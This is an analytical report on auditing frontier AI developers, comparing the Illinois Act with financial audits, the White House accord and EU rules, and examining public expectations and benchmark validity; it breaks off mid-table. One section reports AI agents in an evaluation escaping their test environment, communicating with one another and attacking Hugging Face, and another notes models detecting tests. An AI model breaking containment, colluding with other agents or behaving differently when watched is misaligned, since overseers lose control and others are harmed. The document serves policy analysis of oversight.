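Under the Illinois Act, a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publishing a misleading statement and failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. An unfavourable audit report could give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, though the report is not itself a violation.

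The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company the Act covers. A fine that size is unlikely to deter a company that expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model a month earlier. Bad publicity may deter it more, as long as the redactions leave enough for journalists to report.

| | Section 404(b) | Illinois Act |
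|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internal control over financial reporting at year-end | Compliance with Section 10, with an assessment of internal controls |
| Criteria | A recognised control framework, usually COSO's | The duties in Section 10 and the developer's own framework |
| Author of the criteria | An expert body that consulted the public | Legislators for the general duties; the developer for thresholds, tests and safeguards |
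| Auditor | The accounting firm that audits the accounts, registered with the PCAOB | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| Overseer | The PCAOB inspects auditors, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB | None for auditors; the Attorney General enforces the Act against developers |
| Reader | Investors, who see the whole opinion | The developer sees the whole report; the state and the public get redacted copies |
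| Sanction | A published adverse opinion; SEC enforcement and possible shareholder lawsuits | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

The criteria are the most important difference in the table. Section 404 auditors can disagree about how many contracts to test, but they know that the pump company has to record revenue in the right year. In Illinois, two auditors could examine equally dangerous models at different developers and properly reach opposite conclusions, because the developers made different promises.

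### Other American proposals

California legislators have considered having someone other than the developer write the criteria. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have submitted a plan for judging risk. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers couldn't have written their own criteria, but they might have chosen the most lenient certifier.

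AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, and would have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and report, but it wouldn't by itself show whether they are competent.

Virginia's HB 797, California's proposed Assure Act, and a federal bill that OpenAI backed in September 2026 also include independent checks on AI developers or their systems. None of the state proposals had made audits of frontier developers mandatory when Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, which Levi and colleagues describe as the first state law of its kind. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that President Trump still opposed it.

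Federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Under the Act, the state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, including a requirement for audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. A developer can then comply with the designated federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as a violation of the Illinois Act.

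### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised audits a year before Illinois requires them. The accord is voluntary, so it would be hard to treat as a federal document that "requires" an audit under the Illinois Act. Rugaber and colleagues quote the accord as allowing that legislation "may make sense" over time.

The September text listed four commitments without dates. The companies agreed on the dates on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton knows the financial precedent well because he led the SEC in 2020, when it exempted low-revenue companies from the internal control audit.

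By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their reports.

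The auditor's task has also become less clear. In the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, says the White House said in December that the companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor of controls might check once a year that staff investigate every alarm about a model behaving strangely, whereas someone who monitors model safety would presumably watch the models continuously and raise the alarm. The December wording may be loose drafting, but the companies have to put one job or the other in their contracts.

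The controls are supposed to track the models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies set the standards for these controls, as they do for their Illinois frameworks. An auditor hired in December could help improve the draft standards, but would then be judging standards it had helped write.

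In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation can move quickly, and the companies agreed dates within about two months of signing. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor is less satisfied, arguing that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

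Companies covered by both arrangements could use the 2027 audits as practice. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins, to find and fix problems early. The rushed start of Section 404 supports this advice.

### External evaluation in the European Union

The European Union relies more on outside evaluation than on audit. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

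Companies that accept the Code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two main exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may be realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the promise. The evaluators produce evidence about a model and do not certify that the company followed its framework. The Code also mentions outside assurance on a company's risk procedures, but only where appropriate.

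The AI Office, part of the European Commission, judges whether companies comply. Companies send it their frameworks and a risk report on each model, and it can ask for more information and run its own evaluations. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

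Here, outsiders supply evidence and officials decide what it means. The arrangement therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to question what the companies send, rather than on whether readers correctly interpret a private auditor's conclusion. In Illinois, the private auditor draws the conclusion, and the Attorney General may never see all the reasons for it.

### Developers that sell shares to the public

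A developer that lists its shares in the United States is also subject to Section 404 itself. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia already receive an auditor's opinion on their internal controls every year. A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to comply. The largest AI developers have too much revenue to use the exemption for emerging growth companies.

These opinions cover only financial reporting. An auditor might test whether a developer records subscription revenue in the right month, or whether AI agents that help keep the books can post entries without approval. Section 404 does not require the auditor to check whether the developer tested if a model could help someone build weapons. One firm could therefore correctly give a company a clean opinion on its "internal control" while another correctly reports that the company's safety controls are poor.

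A company's safety statements to investors carry their own legal risk. According to a Reuters report described by Duball, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from its models' autonomous abilities. In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones.

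Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact that made it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew it was false or misleading. An honest opinion that turns out to be wrong is not automatically a false statement, but the company can be liable if it left out facts investors would need about the basis for the opinion. Anthropic's sentence about its threshold is partly an opinion because it depends on a forecast.

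Section 11 is in some ways stricter than the Illinois Act. The Illinois Act excuses a false statement a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and only the Attorney General can sue. Under Section 11, good faith is no defence for the company, many investors can sue together, and the damages can reflect the fall in the value of the shares they bought. For a large offering, those damages could far exceed $3 million.

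Securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company can comply by describing its dangers candidly. Shareholders would struggle to win damages from a developer that had clearly warned them its models might cause a disaster. The law therefore gives developers a strong reason not to overstate their safety, but less reason to improve it.

Section 11 also makes accountants and other professionals liable for material errors in the parts of a registration statement that they certified, if they agreed to let the company name them and cannot show that they investigated reasonably. An AI auditor could face the same liability if it agreed to be named in a registration statement as having certified a safety report. The Illinois Act itself sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

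## What the public is likely to read into an AI audit

An auditor who reports that a developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Illinois Act certifies that the company met some general legal duties and mostly did what its own framework promised. No developer has received such a report yet, so researchers cannot measure how people will read one. The available evidence is a small British study of how people understand words such as "audit" and several American polls on what people want from AI oversight. It suggests that many readers will take a clean report to mean more than it does, but none of it tests this directly.

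### How people hear the word "audit"

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes focus groups that the research company ran for the British government. The 35 participants each attended two 90-minute online sessions a week apart. In the second session, the moderators attached various terms to particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars or lesson planning, and the researchers graded how much each term reassured people.

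The term "audit" moderately reassured participants. They took it to mean thorough, regular checks, though the term left unclear who was checking or how. "Compliance audit" reassured them little because it sounded like jargon. "Legally compliant" reassured them a great deal, and one participant said that "legal compliance means you know they are doing the right thing".

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, and it may find a company legally compliant. The public's reaction could depend on whether the headline says "compliance audit" or "legally compliant". The second phrase is more reassuring but also more misleading, since a developer can comply by keeping very modest promises. The same participant expected the law to provide a back-up if things went wrong, but the Illinois Act gives people harmed by a model no right to sue under it.

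Participants often thought "governance" meant outside regulation, when it referred to how a company manages itself. A reader who made the same mistake could take an auditor's praise for a developer's governance to mean that the government was supervising the company.

Most participants wanted little detail. They relied on familiar brands, recommendations and marks of approval such as the British Lion on eggs, and they cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. If Americans treat AI audits the same way, few will read the description of methods that Illinois requires, and most will rely on the verdict and perhaps the auditor's name.

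This is early evidence from a few dozen people in one country, and the grades summarise conversations. The participants were thinking about phones, cars, schools and clinics rather than catastrophic risk.

### What Americans say they want

Newer American polls have far larger samples but cover a different question. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 89% said AI companies should have to submit their most powerful models to independent review and 81% wanted the government to have the authority to block a risky system. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, Verasight's fuller account of the same survey, specifies that the review would happen before deployment.

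A large majority of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac University polled in September wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). About eight in ten adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

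| What most respondents want | What the Illinois audit offers |
|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful models before release | A yearly review of the company, possibly months after a release |
| Independent safety benchmarks | A check against thresholds and tests that the developer chose |
| Government power to block a risky system | No power to block a release, though the Attorney General can seek penalties for violations |
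| Government action to keep AI under human control | A check on whether the developer followed its own plan for limiting catastrophic risk |

The table shows that people want much more than they will get. It does not show whether they believe an audit provides what they want, because none of the questions asked what they would conclude from a clean audit report.

Porter divides the gap into unreasonable expectations, deficient standards and deficient performance, and these polls mostly concern deficient standards. Outside experts already test some models before release, so developers could comply with a law that required such tests. People who support a measure in a poll may not want to pay for it. ACCA's respondents, for example, wanted more from auditors but showed little enthusiasm for paying. But most people said yes to the Quinnipiac question even though it mentioned a cost.

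Americans agree less about who should do the checking. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds favoured a test designed by the government. Brundage and colleagues, however, cite polling in which the public preferred testing by independent experts over direct testing by the government. Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, found no consensus, and a fifth of its respondents were unsure. If Americans care as much as the British participants did about who does the checking, the same clean report could reassure some readers and leave others suspicious.

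### The comparison with accountants

Advocates of AI audits may raise expectations further by comparing them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition article that makes this comparison says that accounting firms assure the world's markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM "are true". But accounting firms do not fully audit quarterly reports, and they offer only reasonable assurance even on annual accounts. The article describes the AI auditor's job more accurately, as verifying that a company follows the law on safety protocols. Still, readers who already believe that accountants certify the truth may well expect AI auditors to certify safety.

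In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), Ema, Sato and colleagues in a University of Tokyo study group pointed out that an auditor can examine either an AI system or the internal controls of the company that provides it. When the system is too hard to audit, the auditor may be able to give assurance only about the controls. The group warned that if society still expects AI services to "operate 100% correctly and be safe", an expectation gap will develop.

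The group based this warning on expert interviews and its own discussions, not a survey of the public, and mainly had in mind systems that classify and predict, such as hiring software. Several members worked for the accounting firm Deloitte, which has an interest in limiting what people can blame auditors for. But American policy has since moved in the direction the group described. Under both the Illinois Act and the September text of the White House accord, auditors are asked to assess a company's compliance or controls, not to give an opinion on whether a model is safe.

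Brundage and colleagues count the expectation gap among the failings of financial auditing. They also describe an abstraction error, in which even a careful reader draws a wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate finding about the thing examined. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled, but readers who take that product to represent the company will be misled if staff use a more dangerous version internally with fewer restrictions.

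The word "audit" may lead the public to expect too much at this stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI as part of larger systems, observes that people expect more assurance from an audit than from an evaluation. But more than half of the documents it covers do not specify the auditor's role, and it concludes that the audits they describe are closer to evaluations.

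### A clean report followed by a disaster

Suppose that in October 2028 an auditor reports that a developer substantially complied with Section 10 and lists no material deviations. In December a criminal gang tells the developer's newest model to extort money from hospitals. With little further guidance, the model disables computers at hospitals in several cities, and 60 patients die. The newspapers report that the company had just passed its safety audit.

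Perhaps the developer's framework barred the release of any model that could carry out such an attack in tests by two outside teams. Both teams tested the model thoroughly, it failed to carry out the attack, and the auditor confirmed this from the teams' records. The gang then found a way to draw out an ability that both teams had missed. Anyone who read the clean report as a promise that the model was harmless had an unreasonable expectation, because no auditor could have guaranteed that.

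The case is less clear if the developer released the model in November. The October report was then correct, but it covered a period before the dangerous model was on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want major releases to trigger new reviews. A disappointed reader would be unreasonable to think that the October report covered the November model, but may be quite reasonable to want a law that requires a review before each release.

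Suppose instead that the framework only committed senior staff to "consider relevant evaluations", and the auditor correctly found that one quick test was enough to comply. The fault would then lie in the standard. After a comparable scandal in finance, the IAASB or the PCAOB could give auditors a new duty, as the IAASB recently did for fraud. In Illinois, legislators could amend the Act or the developer could write a stricter framework, but no standard-setter has the job of responding.

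The auditor could also be to blame. Suppose the framework required two outside teams, the developer hired only one, and a manager told the auditor that both had finished. If the auditor accepted this without asking for the second team's report, that would be deficient performance, similar to EY's reliance on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard when it could have asked the bank.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, found that audit reports often did not define acceptable performance in advance. In one audit, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, and the auditors concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether the auditors applied a lax standard or none at all.

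In every version of the hospital case, the public sees a clean report followed by 60 deaths. Journalists could probably tell quickly if the framework was vague, because the developer has to publish it. But anyone would need the auditor's files or the unredacted report to find out whether the auditor had checked the second team's work.

The difference matters in deciding who should pay. Ema and colleagues consider an auditor who gives a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI system before that system causes an accident. They warn that few people will agree to audit AI if the liability is too heavy, and suggest considering exemptions or insurance. An exemption would be fair to the auditor who confirmed both teams' results, but extending it to the auditor who took the manager's word would remove one of an auditor's main reasons to ask for the missing report.

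### Which audit could have warned of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack.

The incident helped create the demand for audits. Claims Journal lists it among the security breaches that increased pressure on President Trump's hands-off approach shortly before the White House accord, and the Transparency Coalition article opens with it. Readers could therefore reasonably assume that the new audits would catch a similar incident, but whether they would depends on what the auditor examines.

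An outside evaluation of what the models could do would probably not have been enough. It might have shown that they were good at hacking, but OpenAI was already testing their hacking abilities. The missing information was whether the test environment could contain them.

An Illinois-style compliance audit would have helped only if OpenAI's framework had made a specific promise about isolating agents during tests and the auditor had considered a lapse material. The auditor might not have, because the Act covers only catastrophic risk, and the auditor might have thought a gap in a test environment unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

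An audit of the company's internal security controls would have been the most likely to give a warning, provided that it covered research systems as well as products. The auditor could have followed one evaluation from set-up to shutdown, as a Section 404 auditor follows one sale, and asked which outside computers the agents could reach and who would notice if they reached one. The auditor could also have hired specialists to try to break out. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing this method from penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its systems. The White House accord seems to point towards this kind of audit, since its controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

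The right audit is easy to design after the event. In January 2026, an auditor with limited time might reasonably have chosen to examine the security of the model weights instead. A test environment that contained the agents in January might also have failed to contain more capable ones in July. Continuous monitoring could have covered those months, but it might have raised the alarm only after the attack began.

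### Whether the gap will be wider than in finance

The expectation gap may be wider for AI audits than for financial audits because the losses could be catastrophic. A financial audit that leaves a 1% chance of an undetected serious error is good enough for many purposes. Suppose six AI developers were audited every year, and each audit left a 1% chance of an undetected serious breach. If the audits were independent, the chance of at least one undetected breach in ten years would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

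Most of those breaches would harm nobody. But people can't diversify away the risk of an attack on their local hospital, as investors can limit the damage from a few bad sets of accounts by spreading their money across hundreds of companies. To bring the ten-year figure down to 1%, each audit could leave only about a one in 6,000 chance of a missed breach, and no auditor could show that an audit had met that standard. People therefore have a better reason to demand near-certainty from AI auditors than from accountants, but are less likely to get it.

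The losses may also fall on people who never relied on the audit. Investors choose to buy shares and can read the auditor's opinion first, but the hospital patients had no such choice. This makes the harm more unjust but doesn't necessarily widen the expectation gap, because people who have never heard of an audit can't misread it. Before a disaster, the misreadings that matter most are by officials who postpone a new rule, or businesses that adopt a model, because they take a clean report as proof of safety. Afterwards, the victims' families will judge the auditor too, and being told that the audit covered compliance rather than safety is unlikely to satisfy them.

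Materiality is also harder to judge in an AI audit. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax, which for the bakery's $90,000 profit would be $4,500. They can also add errors together, so ten $500 mistakes in the same direction would exceed the limit. An AI auditor who finds a skipped test, a late risk summary and an employee with too much access to the model weights has no common unit for adding them up.

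The Illinois Act sets numerical thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but they describe the harm from an incident. To apply them to a skipped test, the auditor would have to estimate how much the omission increased the chance of such an incident. If it added one chance in 10,000 of a $1 billion loss, the expected cost would be $100,000. But nobody can measure probabilities that finely for an event that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues note that there is also no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new certification. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same lapse belongs in the report, and readers would not know which view the report reflected.

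These arguments suggest a wider gap in the part that Porter calls deficient standards, because people want protection that the law does not yet require auditors to provide. They are weaker evidence that an audit will falsely reassure readers, since many Americans are already suspicious of the industry.

Some people may be so wary of AI and the companies developing it that they ignore a clean audit report. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, and Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. Some of the British participants would not trust a driverless car even if it were certified.

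By Porter's measure, people who expect a lot from auditors and believe they deliver little have a wide gap, but their distrust also makes them less likely to take risks because of a clean report. A clean report is more dangerous when people trust the auditor but not the company. The British participants distrusted developers who checked their own products and wanted an independent, expert body to do it, so a respected auditor's name could reassure people whom the developer could not.

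### Specialist readers, stated confidence and published deviations

Misreading could be less common with AI audits than in finance, because the main readers may be specialists. Under the White House accord, they are members of board committees, who can question the auditor directly. Insurers, regulators and large customers can hire people who know what "substantially complied" means. But expertise helps only partly, since the users of accounts in Gold and colleagues' experiment still disagreed with auditors about the auditor's responsibilities. Specialists also pass conclusions on to everyone else, often in fewer words, so a board member who has read 80 pages of qualifications may still tell a reporter that the company passed.

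Auditors could also state how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues want every report to give its scope, exclusions and level of assurance. One of their sample conclusions for a short audit says that "within our three-week evaluation using API access", the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. (API access means sending the model requests from outside, as a customer's software would.) This wording is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "nothing has come to our attention", because the reader can see how little time and access the auditors had.

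In finance, specific warnings seem to work better than general explanations, and a sentence saying that outsiders had three weeks of access is closer to a specific warning. But the public summary has to include that sentence. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor attest that any public summary is fair, which the Illinois Act does not require.

Illinois requires auditors to describe material deviations. If an auditor found substantial compliance but reported that the developer ran an outside test only after releasing the model, readers would see that a developer can substantially comply and still make mistakes, and they could judge how serious this one was.

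The public could also misread published deviations. A developer with a detailed framework makes more commitments that it can fail to meet, so its report may list five deviations while the report on a rival with a vague framework lists none. A reader who only counted deviations would prefer the rival. To avoid that mistake, the reader would have to compare the two frameworks as well as the two audit reports.

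## Auditing without settled standards for AI evaluation

Auditors and readers both need a common measure of safety to compare one AI developer with another. Accountants have common measures of profit and debt. When Section 404 began, they also had criteria for internal control in COSO's framework, although they had no settled view of how much evidence was enough. Auditors judging whether an AI model is safe have not agreed on the criteria or on how much evidence they need. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of audit, but people disagree about whether it makes AI audits more likely to fail.

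### The five tests for suitable criteria

The IAASB requires the criteria for any assurance engagement to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria can meet some of these requirements and not others. In an example from ICAEW, a company measures customer satisfaction by repeat purchases over three months. The measure is reliable because two auditors would count the same number of purchases. But if the company is the only shop in town, the measure is not very relevant, because unhappy customers will come back anyway.

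Accounting rules pass all five tests reasonably well. Two auditors may disagree about how long the bakery's oven will last, but they agree that the bakery must spread the cost over that time. The rules are probably weakest on relevance, since Silicon Valley Bank could follow them and still carry its bonds at $15 billion more than their market value.

COSO's framework is a harder case because the PCAOB accepted it as suitable for Section 404, while ICAEW considers it unsuitable on its own. ICAEW's reason is that someone first has to turn it into specific objectives for the company. At the pump company, one objective would be to record each sale in the year the customer takes ownership. The auditor can then judge the contract review by whether it prevents errors, because accounting rules define what an error is. COSO's framework therefore gets much of its precision from the accounting rules,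 and no comparable rules define what counts as an error for a developer's safety controls.

| Test | Accounting rules | COSO's framework | AI safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Lenders and investors use profit and debt in their decisions | Weak controls make errors in the accounts more likely | A good score may have little connection with harm in use |
| Completeness | The rules cover most ordinary transactions | Five components cover the whole control system | Most tests cover only risks that someone has already described |
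| Reliability | Auditors agree within the range of the estimates | Auditors can disagree about how serious a weakness is | Scores change with the tester's effort and tools |
| Neutrality | An independent body writes the rules | An expert body wrote the framework | The developer often chooses the tests |
| Understandability | Trained readers share the same terms | Companies must add specific objectives | "Safe" has no agreed meaning |

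ICAEW also has a test for vagueness, under which a law is probably too vague to audit against if two materially different versions of the same thing could both count as "properly prepared". Managers should then write a "basis of preparation" that explains how they applied the law, and the auditor's opinion should refer to both documents. The Illinois Act fails this test where it asks developers to describe how they "approach" dangerous abilities. One developer can set a limit of 20% on a weapons test and another can promise to "consider relevant evaluations", and both comply. A developer's framework can act as the basis of preparation, but it then has to pass the five tests itself. The framework with the 20% limit probably could, but the one that only promises to "consider relevant evaluations" could not.

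Criteria must also be available to the people who use the audit report. Anyone can read the accounting rules, but publishing a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could assist an attacker, and a developer could train its model on the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details. Readers would then have to trust that the withheld questions were good ones.

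### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Much of the evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is valid if it measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences up to 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness".

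Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model responds safely to 80 of 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so another model that scores 75 may be just as safe. An auditor who applied a pass mark of 78 without considering this would pass the first model and fail the second over a difference that may be due to chance.

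*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had specified in advance. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. About 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer the same as a recipe for nerve gas. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

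A pass rate also leaves out how often the dangerous situation arises. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 80.6% of violence and extremism prompts in one benchmark. They suggest multiplying the share of prompts the model did not refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. By their figures, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries (0.022 × 0.0005) and a violence request about once in 650 (0.194 × 0.0079). The second rate is roughly 140 times the first, a much larger gap than the refusal rates suggest. Nobody can do this calculation properly for catastrophic risks, because nobody knows how often a competent terrorist will ask for help.

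One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for an ability such as reasoning usually ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly, and some pairs did not agree at all. A benchmark's scoring method better predicted which others it would agree with than its supposed subject did.

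BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias. An auditor could confirm that a BBQ score was accurate and still leave readers with a wrong idea of what it measured.

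Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among the safety benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. Safety may have several parts that vary independently, as a car can have good brakes and poor seat belts. Even then, an auditor would need to know which parts matter and how much of each is enough.

The problem also affects tests of agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks, but second to last on resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material and last on recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The score for harmful tasks counts how much of each task a model completes, so a model that tries to cause harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses.

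In R-Judge, another of these benchmarks, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" identifies every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

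Tests of narrower claims agree more closely. Wang and colleagues found a fairly strong rank correlation (0.72, where 1 would be perfect) between the harmful-task benchmark and a separate test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 19 models, but it suggests that auditors could eventually have reliable criteria for some specific behaviours, even if not for "safety" in general.

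### How hard the testers try

Testers can get different results from the same valid test, partly because they give models different computing budgets. They measure these budgets in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. It also let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space and submit new answers after failed ones. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics.

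AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, shows how much the token budget affected AISI's estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete an eight-hour hacking task. The same model would fall below that threshold with the small budget and exceed it with the large one. Unless the framework specifies a budget, the developer can comply by testing with either, and it has a reason to prefer the smaller.

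More computing power does not always help. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget, probably because it could not check its own answers. A hacker, by contrast, can see whether an attack worked and try again. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a standard that fixed the budget today would understate the capabilities of each new generation by more.

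Testers also use different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), published scores don't separate what a model can do from what the scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they tested.

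According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), benchmarks can overestimate models because a task precise enough to score automatically is also easy to train for. They can also underestimate models because an agent may fail at an incidental obstacle, such as a website's bot check, that a human helper could clear in a minute. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the best an agent can do with such help, rather than its average score.

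In an ordinary audit, more work brings the auditor closer to a fixed answer. A bakery has a certain number of sacks of flour, and counting them twice makes a mistake less likely. A tester who works longer on a model may keep finding new abilities without learning how many remain. AISI points out that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. Models may also pick up signs that they are being tested, a problem discussed in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

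### Annual audits and models that change within weeks

A year's accounts describe a period that has ended. A bakery's profit for 2027 will be the same in 2029 unless someone finds a mistake, so the auditor can take three months to check it. A statement that a model is safe, however, is partly a forecast of what people will do with it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of roughly one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, a model released at a random point in the year would wait six months on average for the next year-end, and one or two newer models would probably have appeared by then. Developers also adjust safeguards, tools and instructions between releases. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that a model can respond differently to the same input by chance, so a single test is never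 enough.

An audit conclusion can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers discover new jailbreaks and computing gets cheaper. If most criminals can't afford 50 million tokens this year but can next year, an attacker may be able to use the model for 14-hour tasks when the auditor planned for 2-hour ones.

Some parts of a developer change more slowly than others. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels by what they examine, and rate how quickly the conclusions at each level go out of date. Conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest. Those about surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer, and those about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they wrote about a company's internal auditors, but the same reasoning applies to external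 ones.

An annual audit therefore suits governance and, to a lesser extent, security. For the models, Brundage and colleagues would add automated monitoring between the reviews that major releases trigger, and have findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. An audit opinion might cover one version of a model with its safeguards on and no internet access, and expire if the developer changes any of these, a condition that a clean opinion on last year's accounts doesn't need.

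### What an auditor can certify today

An auditor does not have to settle what "safe" means in order to check whether a developer kept a specific promise.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Can an auditor certify it now? |
|---|---|---|
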